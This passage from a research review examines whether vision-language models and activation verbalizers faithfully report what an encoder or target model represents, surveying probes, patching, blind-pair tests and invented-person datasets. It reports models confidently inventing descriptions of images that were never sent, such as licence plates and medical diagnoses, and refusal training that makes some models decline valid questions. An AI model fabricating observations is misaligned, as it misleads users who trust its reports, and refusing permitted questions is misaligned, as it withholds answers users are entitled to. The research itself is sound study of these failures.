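They also trained probes on the web pictures used for the grafts and tested them on COCO. When a probe could detect an object from an encoder's activations, the graft could usually name it too. But BEIT did much worse with the change of pictures, scoring 0.3 lower for animals than when the probes were trained on COCO itself.

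So BEIT had learned many everyday categories, but weakly, and in a form that transfers poorly from one collection of photographs to another. It is too strong to say that BEIT never learned them, or that the linear layer alone was to blame. These conclusions don't extend to the paper's own example, the hippo, because the probes never tested it. COCO has a label for elephants but not hippos, and CIFAR-100 has no hippo label either. Even a failed linear probe would not have proved that BEIT lacked the distinction.

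The role of language is less clear than it seemed in 2022. The three encoders also differed in design, in training pictures and in how many lists of numbers they passed to GPT-J (196 for BEIT and 2 for NF-ResNet). *Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removed most of these differences by training CLIP and DINO, a method that learns from pictures alone, with the same design and data until both did about equally well on a standard object-naming test. CLIP's activations still responded more to object categories and written text, and DINO's more to colours and styles. When each was built into a vision-language model, CLIP did better on questions about text, and DINO did slightly better on questions that depended mainly on visual detail.

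With enough scale, encoders trained only on pictures can close the overall gap with CLIP. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025), from Meta, compares the two kinds of training on the same large collection of web pictures, using encoders of up to 7 billion weights. The picture-only encoders gained more from added size and data, and matched CLIP on a wide range of visual questions. The collection was meant for training CLIP-style models, so captions may still have influenced which pictures it contains. Even so, the results show that an encoder trained without words doesn't necessarily lack the categories that words name. Researchers who want to study a missing distinction have to test whether the network lacks it, because they can't infer that from how it was trained.

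### Pictures that CLIP encodes almost alike

Another approach is to find pairs of pictures that an encoder fails to separate and see what a language module says about them. Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, did this with CLIP, the encoder most open vision-language models used at the time. They searched two large image collections for "CLIP-blind pairs", which CLIP encoded almost identically (similarity above 0.95, where 1 is the maximum) but DINOv2, an encoder trained without language, placed far apart (below 0.6). For example, one picture might show a dog facing left and the other a dog facing right.

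They wrote 300 simple questions about 150 of these pairs, such as which way the dog faces. A model scored only if it answered correctly for both pictures, so random guessing would earn 25%. People averaged 95.7%. Of the systems available in late 2023, only GPT-4V and Gemini beat chance, and GPT-4V was still more than 50 points behind people. When GPT-4V was wrong, it often invented an explanation.

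Scores below chance are expected if a module cannot detect the difference between two dogs. A module that receives the same numbers for both will give the same answer twice if it always picks the likeliest word. It will then be right about exactly one dog and score zero for the pair. The low scores therefore suggest that the models consistently gave the likeliest answer.

Tong and colleagues found other signs that the encoder was at fault. They sorted the questions into nine types, such as orientation, counting and viewpoint. Two models built on CLIP did poorly on largely the same types as CLIP itself, with correlations above 0.7. Mixing DINOv2's activations into LLaVA, another model built on CLIP, raised its score on the pairs from 5.5% to 18.7% but made it worse at following instructions.

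The encoder is less blind than this suggests. CLIP produces a single summary of each picture and a separate list of numbers for each small patch. It uses only the summary to match pictures to captions, whereas most language modules receive the patch numbers. Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, compared CLIP with LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model that uses the same frozen encoder. On pairs of photographs that differ only in whether one object is to the left or right of another, CLIP matched both captions correctly for 1.9% of pairs and LLaVA-1.5 for 93.2%. On the CLIP-blind questions, LLaVA-1.5's lead was smaller, 36% to 14%.

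The patches explain much of this. When Li and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5 to receive only the summary, its score on left and right fell to 8.7%, compared with 68.9% for a version they trained the same way with all the patches. Further experiments indicated that the order of the patches carries some of the information. For example, if the numbers that indicate a mug come early in each row, the mug is on the left.

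When CLIP matches images with text, it can't choose between "left" and "right". The language module attached to it in LLaVA-1.5 can, and is nearly always correct. The module extracts a relation that plays almost no part in CLIP's own matching. An auditor would therefore be wrong to take "the mug is to the left of the plate" as evidence that CLIP distinguishes left from right, but also wrong to dismiss the sentence as confabulation by the module. LLaVA-1.5's language model also had further training on pictures, so the system is not a pure graft.

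### Changing the encoder under the same language model

If a module's inventions came entirely from its prior, they would stay the same whichever encoder it was attached to. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective for Large Vision-Language Models*, tested something close to this by building vision-language models with the same recipe but different encoders. They gave each model about 10,000 examples, made from 2,000 pictures. Each example paired a picture with an accurate caption and one that GPT-4o-mini had written to contain a specific error, such as a wrong colour or an object that wasn't there. A model made a mistake if it assigned the false caption the higher probability.

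The mistakes varied with the encoder. Models with CLIP were better at judging whether an object was present, while models with DINOv2 were better at judging colours and actions. Models with Vary, an encoder trained to read text, made far fewer mistakes about text. The result for colour fits what Liu and colleagues found about DINO. At least some of a module's mistakes therefore depend on what its encoder distinguishes well. However, this test measures which of two given captions a model prefers. A model that rejects a false detail in a given caption may still include one in a caption it writes.

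Kuhn, Serra and colleagues (2026), in *LeVLJEPA*, came closer to pure grafting by keeping both the encoder and the language model frozen and training only a small bridge between them. They compared three encoders that had the same design and had learned from the same 92 million captioned pictures, but by different methods. The encoders performed about equally well when linear probes were applied to their summaries of the picture. But when attached to a language model, the encoder trained by the new method produced the most accurate answers on three sets of visual questions, with each of two language models.

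A probe on the summary may therefore be a poor guide to what a module receives, just as CLIP's own matching was. The choice of layer also matters. *Perception Encoder* (2025) connected several encoders, including DINOv2, to the same Llama model, after searching for the best intermediate layer of each. Attaching a module to a poor layer could make an encoder seem to lack a distinction it has. The language model can lose information too. *Blinded by Language* reports that vision-language models recognise objects 10 to 15% less accurately than their own encoders do.

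### Asking a model what it can see

All of these studies test claims about pictures. Read strictly, the title question is about a model's descriptions of its own abilities, and very few researchers have compared a vision-language model's descriptions of its vision with its performance on visual tasks.

A model's description of a way of seeing may have no connection with how the model processes a picture. *Diagnosing Vision Language Models' Perception by Leveraging Human Methods* (2025) tested models with Ishihara plates, the dotted pictures that doctors use to detect colour blindness. The models could explain colour blindness and describe the test. But when asked to respond as a colour-blind person would, they gave the answers of someone with normal vision, even after being given further descriptions and example pictures.

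The most direct evidence comes from *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (Kim and Moon, 2026). According to their review, earlier studies nearly always asked whether a model could answer one particular question, or had answered it correctly. Kim and Moon instead asked about whole kinds of task, such as counting objects, reading text or judging which of two things is nearer. Each prompt defined the task in a sentence, showed two examples with their pictures and asked how many of 100 new questions the model would get right. They also measured the actual accuracy of 27 open models and 6 commercial ones on 12,855 questions.

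Of the 26 open models that answered in the required format, 23 overestimated their accuracy. The average prediction was 84%, against an actual accuracy of 72%. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 underestimated its accuracy by 18 points and Gemini 3.8 Flash by 12. A few models, mostly from Mistral, often predicted 0% accuracy, in many cases adding that they couldn't process images, although they had just received two. This false claim about their abilities most likely comes from text by or about chatbots that really couldn't process images.

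The open models were even worse at predicting which tasks would be hard for them. Given two kinds of task, their predictions identified the harder one 52% of the time, barely better than chance. When Kim and Moon asked directly which of two tasks a model would do better on, the answers were right only 42% of the time. GLM-4.6V-Flash, which they chose as a typical open model, predicted that it would score 80% on judging where objects are and 82% on mathematics with diagrams, but it scored 88% and 52%. With other example questions, the open models' predictions identified the harder task 58% to 68% of the time, still far below the 94% achieved by assuming that tasks that are hard for other models are hard for a given model too.

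That last figure points to a trap. A model could predict its own weaknesses well by knowing what is difficult for vision-language models in general, without any information about itself. Kim and Moon separate the two with a pair of fitted lines. For each kind of task, let y be the model's accuracy, p its prediction and R the average accuracy of the other models. Then

y = α + βR + e

p = α′ + β′R + d

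where α, β, α′ and β′ are constants chosen to fit the data. The remainder e is how much better or worse the model does than the other models' results suggest, and d is the same for its prediction. If a model knows something about itself in particular, e and d should rise and fall together. A model that only repeats common knowledge about what is hard would score zero.

The correlation between them averaged 0.12 across the open models. Replacing each model's predictions with those that other models had made about themselves lowered it to −0.01, but the difference could be due to chance. So the stated predictions contain little or no information about the particular model that makes them.

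Kim and Moon trained three models to predict their own accuracy and tested them on kinds of task left out of the training. The models' average predictions came within about 2 points of their actual accuracy. When the same models were trained on another model's results, their predictions moved towards that model's accuracy instead. Neither kind of training taught the models which tasks were hard for them in particular. A system can therefore learn to state a plausible figure for its accuracy without inspecting its own vision.

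But the models did have some of the missing information. Kim and Moon had each model answer five questions of every kind and, without grading the answers, averaged the probability it gave them. Using this average raised the correlation with the model's particular strengths and weaknesses to 0.26, and the correlation was positive for 23 of the 26 open models. With all the questions of each kind, the correlation reached 0.78 for GPT-6 Luna, compared with −0.03 for its stated predictions. When the models were asked right after each answer to say in words how confident they were, their replies recovered little of this information.

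These are complete vision-language models, and most of them were trained extensively on pictures and questions together. A pure graft has had much less opportunity to learn what its encoder can distinguish, so its claims about its abilities are unlikely to be more accurate. The kinds of task are also broad. No one appears to have asked a graft whether it can tell hippos from elephants and then checked the answer against a probe of the frozen encoder. Until someone does, Kim and Moon's results suggest giving the graft photographs of both animals and comparing the probabilities of the two words, rather than asking it.

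## How much of a description depends on the vision network at all?

The simplest way to find out what a language model contributes to a description is to remove the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) did this with leading commercial models. They wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories ranging from brain scans to licence plates, and sent them with no image attached. A typical question was "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" GPT-5 then judged whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed any doubt.

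On average, the models confidently described the absent images more than 60% of the time. The researchers call such a description a mirage. Gemini-3-Pro gave a Texas licence plate number and said a crowd contained exactly 98 people. When asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and each listed anatomical features that fit its answer. Adding a commonly used instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models.

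The invented findings also tended to be dramatic. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, with a prompt that falsely said an image was attached. The model reported disease more often than normal results, and heart attacks and melanomas were among its most common diagnoses. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that this happens because images enter training collections when they show something noteworthy, so the most likely image for a medical question is an abnormal one.

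The models were versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5. All learned from pictures and text together, so they are not pure cases of a language module attached to a vision network. Newer models have since replaced these 2025 versions, so the 60% figure may not hold for current models.

### Black pictures

A graft still receives activations when the photograph is black, so a black image is a closer test of a graft than a missing image. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, gave nine open models 1,000 questions, first with the real photographs and then with black images. The table shows six of the models.

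| Model | Correct with the photograph | Invented an answer for a black image |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 75.8% | 1.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 73.5% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.1% | 45.8% |
| Molmo2-4B | 71.3% | 99.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 68.1% | 14.2% |
| Pixtral-12B | 66.9% | 91.0% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Molmo2-4B are almost equally accurate with photographs, but Molmo2-4B invents answers for black images more than twice as often. Larger models don't reliably invent fewer answers either. The rate was 45.8% for the 11-billion-weight version of Llama-3.2-Vision and 76.4% for the 90-billion-weight version. Hong and Quan suspect that Qwen3-VL's near-perfect record comes from the later stages of its training, though they can't separate the effects of those stages from those of other changes between generations.

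Many of the invented answers did not come from a failure to register that the image was black. In 28.1% of all cases, the black image made sentences such as "The image is completely black" much more probable and clearly changed the probabilities of the model's words, yet the model still invented an answer. (Earlier versions of the paper gave 75.9%, because they counted many refusals as inventions.)

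### Right answers without a picture

A mirage can contain the correct answer. Asadi and colleagues tested four of the commercial models on six widely used sets of visual questions, with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept an average of 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with them.

This ratio makes the models look more independent of the images than they are, because it includes lucky guesses. One of the six sets consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans. A model that answers 70% of these correctly with the scans would get about 50% by guessing at random without them, and so keep 71% of its accuracy. Most questions in the other sets offer four or five options, so guessing raises the ratio less there.

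A second experiment used a language model that can't process images. The researchers trained Qwen2.5, with 3 billion weights, on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On a held-out test from the same collection, it beat all the commercial models they compared it with, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations. This shows that a system with no vision network can produce accurate answers and convincing visual explanations. It doesn't show that anyone can diagnose patients without X-rays, and the comparison is unfair to the radiologists, who hadn't studied 100,000 questions from the collection.

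Researchers often test how well a model can answer without an image by telling it that the image is missing and asking it to guess. When Asadi and colleagues did this with GPT-5.1, it was less accurate on all three sets of questions than when they removed the images without comment. On one set that covers 30 academic subjects, it did worse in 23 and better in 5. They propose that a model behaving as if it had an image can draw on associations that it doesn't use when guessing. The explanation may be simpler, since the new instruction also asked for written reasons and may have made the model more cautious. In either case, telling a model to guess can underestimate how well it can answer without the image.

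None of these tests shows how often a model ignores an image that is present. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of this in the activations of two open models. They labelled an answer as mirage-like if the model gave nearly the same answer, in similar words, without the image. Probes could predict this label from activations inside the language model but not from the vision encoder or the connecting layers. For much of the data, the probes had to fail on the encoder, because the matched examples shared an image and differed only in the wording of the question, which the encoder never receives. The label is also imperfect, because a model may still have used the image for an answer it could have guessed.

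Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers directly from patterns in the text. In the other, it forms internal activations like those for a real picture and answers from those activations. They present this as a hypothesis and haven't tested it by changing the activations.

### A blue banana called yellow

The opposite problem occurs when the vision network supplies the right information but the language model's answer doesn't reflect it. If a graft's encoder separates blue bananas from yellow ones but the module writes "yellow" for both, an auditor may wrongly conclude that the encoder can't distinguish the colours.

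Researchers use probes to test whether a model's activations contain the right answer for pictures the model gets wrong. In most of the studies below, the probes read activations inside the language model, after the connecting layer. Success there suggests that the information got through that layer, although the language model may also have added something from its prior.

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, tested ten open models on 493 pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. Depending on the model, the colour shown ended up more probable than the object's usual colour for 58% to 96% of the pictures. Probes could read the colour shown well from a tenth of the way through the language model and almost perfectly by halfway, and they did about equally well whether or not the model went on to favour that colour.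 The activations for a blue banana and a yellow one also differed about as much when the model failed as when it succeeded.

The failures therefore don't seem to come from missing colour information. But colour is an easy property, and the researchers altered it to conflict with the models' learned associations, so the study can't show what share of ordinary errors has the same cause. When the researchers strengthened the colour signal in the early layers of three models, accuracy rose by at most 3.8 percentage points.

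In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) used pictures edited to show the wrong number of parts, such as an ostrich with three legs. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of 197 ordinary pictures, but gave the same number for the edited versions of 131 of those 138. The researchers also trained probes to read a count from one to nine at each layer. In 49.8% of the cases where the model gave the usual number for an edited picture, a reliable probe at some intermediate layer assigned a probability above one half to the number actually shown. The figure for the 7-billion-weight version was 62.5%.

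The researchers also blurred the pictures in twelve question sets in steps, until no outlines remained. In one set of yes-or-no questions about objects, about half of the answers stayed the same at every step, and more than 90% of these were correct. A model can therefore get much of its score on that set from answers that don't change as visual detail is lost.

Two other studies can be harder to interpret than their headline figures suggest. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred only the part of each picture that the question was about. Across six open models and three sets of questions, this barely changed the next-word probabilities for 40% to 97% of the examples. On 83 of these examples, probes on the models' vision encoders distinguished blurred pictures from clean ones 72% to 79% of the time, but the models' answers changed for only 2% to 11%.

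Zhang subtracts one percentage from the other and calls the result a gap, but a probe that guesses would score 50%. Zhang also chose the 83 examples because one of the models had hardly reacted to the blur. Most importantly, the probes detected blur, not the right answer. If a blurred dog is still recognisable as a dog, the answer should stay the same. On the CLIP-blind questions from the previous section, Qwen3-VL's error rate was 15% on the pictures where blur affected it least and 25% on those where blur affected it most.

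*NoLan* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines cases in which LLaVA-1.5 was wrong about whether an object was in a picture. LLaVA's CLIP encoder, used alone to match the picture with a phrase naming the object, was right in 83% of these cases. The researchers conclude that the encoder can detect the objects and that the errors come mainly from the language model. But their precision and recall figures imply that the object was present in about 82% of the cases, so a detector that always answered "present" would have been right almost as often as CLIP.

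Their second result is better evidence. They compared LLaVA-1.5's next-word probabilities with those its language model produced from the question alone, without the picture. The two were much closer when LLaVA-1.5 answered wrongly (a divergence of 0.46, where 0 means identical) than when it answered correctly (1.20).

### Missing or unused?

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, made the most careful attempt to measure how many errors come from missing information and how many from unused information. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs. People had already labelled each object's location and attributes.

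1. It takes the activations for the patches of the picture that contain the object, at every layer of the language model.
2. It converts them into a ranking of words, using the table of weights with which the model normally chooses its next word.
3. At each layer, it measures how many rival words, such as "red" and "blue", rank below the right one, such as "yellow".
4. A small trained classifier combines the scores from all layers and decides whether the information is present.

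A second probe checks whether the activations also indicate where the object is. If both probes succeed on a picture that the model got wrong, the researchers count the error as a case of unused information. By this measure, 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's are cases of unused information.

These figures depend on how often the probe is wrong. If it misses information that is present, the true share is higher. If it finds information that isn't there, the true share is lower. Let μ be the true share of errors in which the information was present, n the share in which the probe found nothing, and c the probability that the probe finds nothing when the information really is missing. The probe's negative results include a fraction c of the cases with missing information, so

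n ≥ (1 − μ)c, and therefore μ ≥ 1 − n/c

For LLaVA, n is 15.6%. If the probe never found information that wasn't there, c would be 1 and μ would be at least 84.4%. If c were 0.5, μ could be as low as 68.8%, and if c were 0.2, as low as 22%.

Nobody can measure c directly, because that would require knowing which activations lack the information. Veikherman and colleagues estimate it by adding visual noise to the objects and counting how often the probe then finds nothing. Assuming this rate is no higher than the true c, they calculate that unused information explains at least 77.5% of LLaVA's errors and 61.0% of Qwen's. The bound for LLaVA corresponds to a c of about 0.69.

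The assumption may fail in a way that matters for grafts. If the encoder's activations indicate a fire hydrant but not its colour, the language model's layers might add "red" because hydrants are often red, and the probe would then count the colour as present. Visual noise can prevent this mistake by hiding the hydrant as well as its colour. The estimate of c would then be too high, and so would the minimum share of unused information.

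The researchers also tested their diagnosis by making the language model give more weight to the part of the picture containing the object. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found the information and 12% of the others. The difference supports the diagnosis, but about three-quarters of the errors attributed to unused information remained.

Zhang (2026), who also wrote the blur study, gives a third estimate in *Encoded but Disconnected*. Zhang asked three models yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a picture, and counted an error as "encoded" if the right answer was the most likely word in at least one of a range of middle layers. The table compares this estimate with the other two.

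| Questions about | Model | Errors in which a probe found the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parts in edited pictures | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 49.8% |
| Number of parts in edited pictures | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.5% |
| Colour, material or shape | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.0% |
| Colour, material or shape | LLaVA-1.6-7B | 84.4% |
| Whether an object is present | InternVL3-8B | 68.5% |
| Whether an object is present | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 74.5% |
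| Whether an object is present | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 91.0% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B appears three times, with figures from 62.5% to 91.0%, but the questions and the difficulty of the tests differ. A probe must pick the true count from nine options, while a yes-or-no readout has only two plausible answers and can succeed at any layer. The counting figures also cover only the errors in which the model gave the usual number.

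The 91.0% figure is probably the least reliable. Zhang reports that when a model wrongly answered "no", the middle layers favoured "yes" at least 95% of the time, but when it wrongly answered "yes", they favoured "no" less than 5% of the time. The middle layers may therefore produce "yes" by default, whatever the picture contains. The paper's more detailed counts fit this explanation well for LLaVA but less well for the other two models.

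These models probably often make errors because they don't use information they have, and this may be the main cause of errors about simple properties such as colour. The exact share of errors it causes is uncertain, and the remaining errors don't necessarily come from missing information, because a probe can fail to find information that is there. All three estimates come from open models with no more than 8 billion weights.

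### Moving activations from one picture to another

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information that a probe finds. Researchers copy activations from one run of the model into another and check whether the answer changes.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues copied a model's activations for a picture of a yellow banana into its run on a picture of a blue one. When they replaced the activations at every position in one layer, 60% to 84% of the answers changed from the colour in the picture to the usual one. This was almost inevitable, because the later layers then had only the yellow banana's activations to work from. The more informative result is that replacing only the positions that held the picture was nearly as effective in most models, while replacing only the text had almost no effect. At that layer, the answer still depended on colour information stored with the picture.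 The test can't explain the cases where the model had already answered "yellow" for the blue banana, because those answers couldn't change to "yellow".

In *Encoded but Disconnected*, Zhang ran a model on a picture it had got wrong and copied in middle-layer activations from a picture it had got right. The answer changed to the correct one in 0 of 50 pairs for LLaVA, 0 of 44 for Qwen, and at most 1 of 50 for InternVL3 at any one layer and position. Zhang concludes that the right answer can be read from the middle layers but doesn't drive the final answer.

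The design makes this conclusion weak. The study used only pairs of pictures whose right answers differed, to avoid simply copying the right answer across. Suppose the right answer for the first picture is "yes" and the model answered "no". The right answer for the second picture must then be "no", which the model had given. Copying the second picture's activations across would probably leave the first answer at "no", even if the middle layers strongly influence the output. Each test also replaced the activations at only one position, and Nooralahzadeh and colleagues had found that replacing only the last position almost never changes a colour answer.

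Zhou and colleagues avoided the first of these problems by copying activations from a run on an edited picture into a run on the ordinary version. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, copying from the early and middle layers hardly affected the answer, while copying from roughly the last quarter of the layers shifted it towards the edited number. The true count may therefore be readable well before it has much influence on the answer. However, they too replaced activations at only one position, so after an early copy the later layers could still use information about the ordinary picture from every other position.

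### Training a model to decline

One remedy for a model that answers from its prior instead of the picture is to train it to decline when the picture doesn't support an answer. Ordinary training does little to teach this, as explained earlier, so Ahmed and colleagues add two training stages and keep the vision encoder frozen throughout.

The first stage adjusts only the connecting layer, so that the right image matches each question better than four wrong ones do. The second stage adjusts a small set of weights added to the language model. It presents each question four times, with the right image, a black image, a wrong image from the same field (such as another chest X-ray) and a wrong image from a different field. The target is the correct answer for the right image and a refusal for the other three.

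The researchers ran this training 15 times on ten models and tested each with 1,000 new questions. The models gave unsupported answers for 45.0% to 88.2% of the black and wrong images before training, and for 2.9% to 18.1% afterwards. The averages for four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B show where the improvement came from and what drawbacks it had.

| Image given | Kind of mistake | Before | After |
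|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Unsupported answer | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, different field | Unsupported answer | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, same field | Unsupported answer | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right | False refusal | 2.6% | 14.8% |

False refusals ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% across the four runs. In the worst case, one run of InternVL3-8B refused 44.3% of valid questions, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

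The second stage seems to account for most of the improvement. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the first stage alone raised the rate of unsupported answers from 45.0% to 72.6%. The paper proves that a model that ignores images can't be optimal under a contrast between right and wrong images, but the first stage uses a different contrast. When the researchers trained with the contrast from the proof, the rate of unsupported answers stayed near its original level.

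Further tests on the same model support the argument about ordinary training. Extra training with only the right images raised the rate of unsupported answers from 44.7% to 96.4%. Adding black images to that training eliminated unsupported answers for black images, but the model still gave unsupported answers for 91.6% of wrong images. The model's refusals carried over well to subjects left out of training, but much less well to new kinds of unsuitable image.

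A different problem arises when the encoder lacks a concept. Suppose an encoder produces the same activations for hippos and elephants, and a training question asks whether the hippo's mouth is open. The module is trained to answer if the photograph shows the hippo, and to refuse if it shows an elephant, a mismatched image from the same field. But it receives the same question and the same activations in both cases. If the cases are equally common, the loss is lowest when the module gives refusal a probability of one half. Sampling from these probabilities, it would refuse half the time when shown a hippo and answer half the time when shown an elephant.

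Those refusals would also give the wrong reason. The target sentence states that the image doesn't show what the question asks about, which is false when the photograph shows a hippo. If the question is "Which animal is this?", the training discourages caution, because the target for every right photograph is the animal's name.

The results are consistent with this. After training, unsupported answers were most common for wrong images from the same field, especially chest X-rays, where one patient's image may look much like another's. More encouragingly, when the researchers gradually blurred the right images, refusals by one version of the model rose from 22% to 75%, although its training had included no blurred images. But blurring changes the activations in a way the module can detect, whereas a clear photograph of a hippo doesn't reveal to the module that the encoder can't tell hippos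 from elephants.

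## What happens when one language model describes the inside of another?

It is hard to prove that a vision encoder lacks the concept of a hippopotamus, because a probe that finds nothing may be too weak. Language models allow a cleaner test, because researchers can make up a fact, train one model on it and keep it out of the other model's training. Suppose only the verbalizer has learned that Gravos Brixuna, an invented person, plays Zephyrball, an invented sport. If the verbalizer mentions Zephyrball when it describes the other model's activations for that name, the word can't have come from the other model.

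Using one language model to describe another differs from a graft in three ways. The target model lacks a fact rather than a visual distinction, and it can write sentences itself. The verbalizer also usually starts as a copy of the target, whereas a graft joins two separately trained networks.

### How a verbalizer receives activations

Patchscopes, the simplest method, needs no training if the verbalizer is a copy of the target. Researchers give the verbalizer a prompt such as "The country of origin for x" and replace its activation for "x" with the target's activation for the last token of a text. The verbalizer then continues the prompt. Researchers usually insert the activation at each of the verbalizer's layers and collect one answer per layer.

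LatentQA trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations. For example, the target might have instructions to express itself through metaphors about art. The verbalizer receives the target's activations for every token, along with the question "How will the assistant express itself?", and learns to produce an answer taken from those instructions.

Activation oracles are trained in a similar way on a wider mix of about a million examples, including yes-or-no questions and predicting the words around an activation. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, describe how the activation gets in. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens. If r is the oracle's own internal state at a placeholder and h is the target's activation, the oracle continues with

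r′ = r + s‖r‖ · h/‖h‖

where the double bars mean the length of a list of numbers, and s, normally 1, sets the strength. The target therefore supplies only a direction, which the formula rescales to a length that the oracle's later layers can handle.

In all three methods, the verbalizer receives the question as ordinary text, so it can produce a plausible answer even if the activations contribute nothing.

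### The same questions without activations

Li and colleagues tested Patchscopes and LatentQA on two models with 8 billion weights, Llama 3.1 and Ministral. Each model described the activations of a copy of itself. The questions came from earlier research on verbalizers and covered six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or the company behind a product. For comparison, the researchers also gave each model the original text and the question without the activations.

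| Method | Llama 3.1 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Text and question only | 64% | 68% |

The verbalizers did no better than a model that only read the text. Anyone with the text and some general knowledge could answer these questions, so we can't use them to tell whether an answer came from the target's processing. The result also doesn't show that the verbalizers ignored the activations. The Patchscopes scores are unstable too. When Li and colleagues ran the same Llama test with the computations in a different order, the average rose from 38% to 49%.

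A verbalizer doesn't receive the text, but it may be able to recover it. Li and colleagues trained another copy of Llama to reconstruct the text from the activations for all its tokens, and the reconstructions were nearly word for word. An ordinary Llama then answered the questions from the reconstructed texts and averaged 64%, the same as LatentQA. LatentQA's whole score could therefore come from recovering the input text.

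Reconstruction from a single activation was much worse. One text mentioned a team "moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005", but the reconstruction had the team moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005. The activation seems to have conveyed that a team moved to a new stadium, and the reconstructing model filled in a famous one.

### People who do not exist

To test whether a verbalizer draws on the target model's knowledge or its own, Li and colleagues created PersonaQA, a set of 72 invented people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They trained the target model, but not the verbalizer, on 500 short biographies and interviews for each person. They then gave the target "My name is" followed by one of the names, and had the verbalizer answer questions about that person from the target's activations.

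The data has three versions. In the original, the details fit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the shuffled version, the details are swapped between people, and in the fantasy version, both the names and the details are invented. The table shows how often each method named the right country with Llama.

| Version | Example | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA |
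|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Mohammad Aziz, from Pakistan | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz, from France | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Fantasy | Gravos Brixuna, from Veloria | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LatentQA appears to do well on the original version, but a name like Mohammad Aziz already suggests a country. On the shuffled version, where the name is misleading, its accuracy drops sharply. Li and colleagues found that 94% of its answers for the shuffled target matched the original countries. For example, the verbalizer described Aziz as Pakistani, although the target had learned that he was French.

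Li and colleagues conclude that the verbalizer relied on its own associations. But the target also started as a Llama model, and training it to treat Mohammad Aziz as French may not have removed its older association between the name and Pakistan. If that association remained, "Pakistan" might be a fair description of the activations, even though it contradicts what the target had learned most recently.

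The fantasy version rules out such associations. The target had learned the invented facts fairly well, and 86% of the time it correctly completed a sentence about where someone came from. Yet both verbalizers got every answer wrong on all six attributes. Verbalizers can therefore fail to convey what a target has learned, but this failure has at least two possible causes. The verbalizer would have had to produce words it had never encountered, such as "Veloria", and the activations for a bare introduction may not have contained the person's country.

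### When only the verbalizer has learned the facts

The most direct test reverses this arrangement. Li and colleagues made a larger fantasy set with 200 people and at most ten possible answers for each attribute. They trained the verbalizer on biographies and interviews of 160 of these people, then trained it to read activations. They attached it first to a target model that had learned the same fantasy world, and then to an ordinary Llama that had never been trained on it. If the verbalizer described only what was in the activations, it should score zero with the ordinary Llama.

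| Attribute | Patchscopes, target has the facts | Patchscopes, target lacks them | LatentQA, target has the facts | LatentQA, target lacks them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 18% | 24% | 20% | 12% |
| Food | 35% | 38% | 25% | 45% |
| Drink | 33% | 34% | 33% | 28% |
| Music genre | 47% | 42% | 23% | 23% |
| Sport | 34% | 35% | 15% | 26% |
| Board game | 43% | 50% | 28% | 28% |
| Average | 35% | 37% | 24% | 27% |

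With the ordinary Llama, the scores ranged from 12% to 50%, if anything slightly higher than with the target that had learned the facts. The comparison is rough, because the test with the trained target used people left out of the verbalizer's training, while Li and colleagues describe the other test as using names the verbalizer had learned. Still, these figures provide no evidence that the target's knowledge made any difference.

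Some of these correct answers must be lucky guesses. If there are ten equally common answers and the verbalizer makes n independent guesses, the chance that at least one is right is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

LatentQA gives one answer, so random guessing would score 10%. Its average of 27% is well above that, but if some answers are more common than others, always guessing the most common one would score more than 10%.

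Patchscopes benefits far more from guessing, because the researchers counted an item as correct if the answer from any layer was right. This size of Llama 3.1 has 32 layers, and 32 independent guesses among the ten options would include the right one 97% of the time. The real answers surely repeat one another, and many probably contain none of the options. But even four or five independent guesses would score between 34% and 41%, about what Patchscopes achieved. Its scores are therefore very weak evidence that it recovered the right person from the activations.

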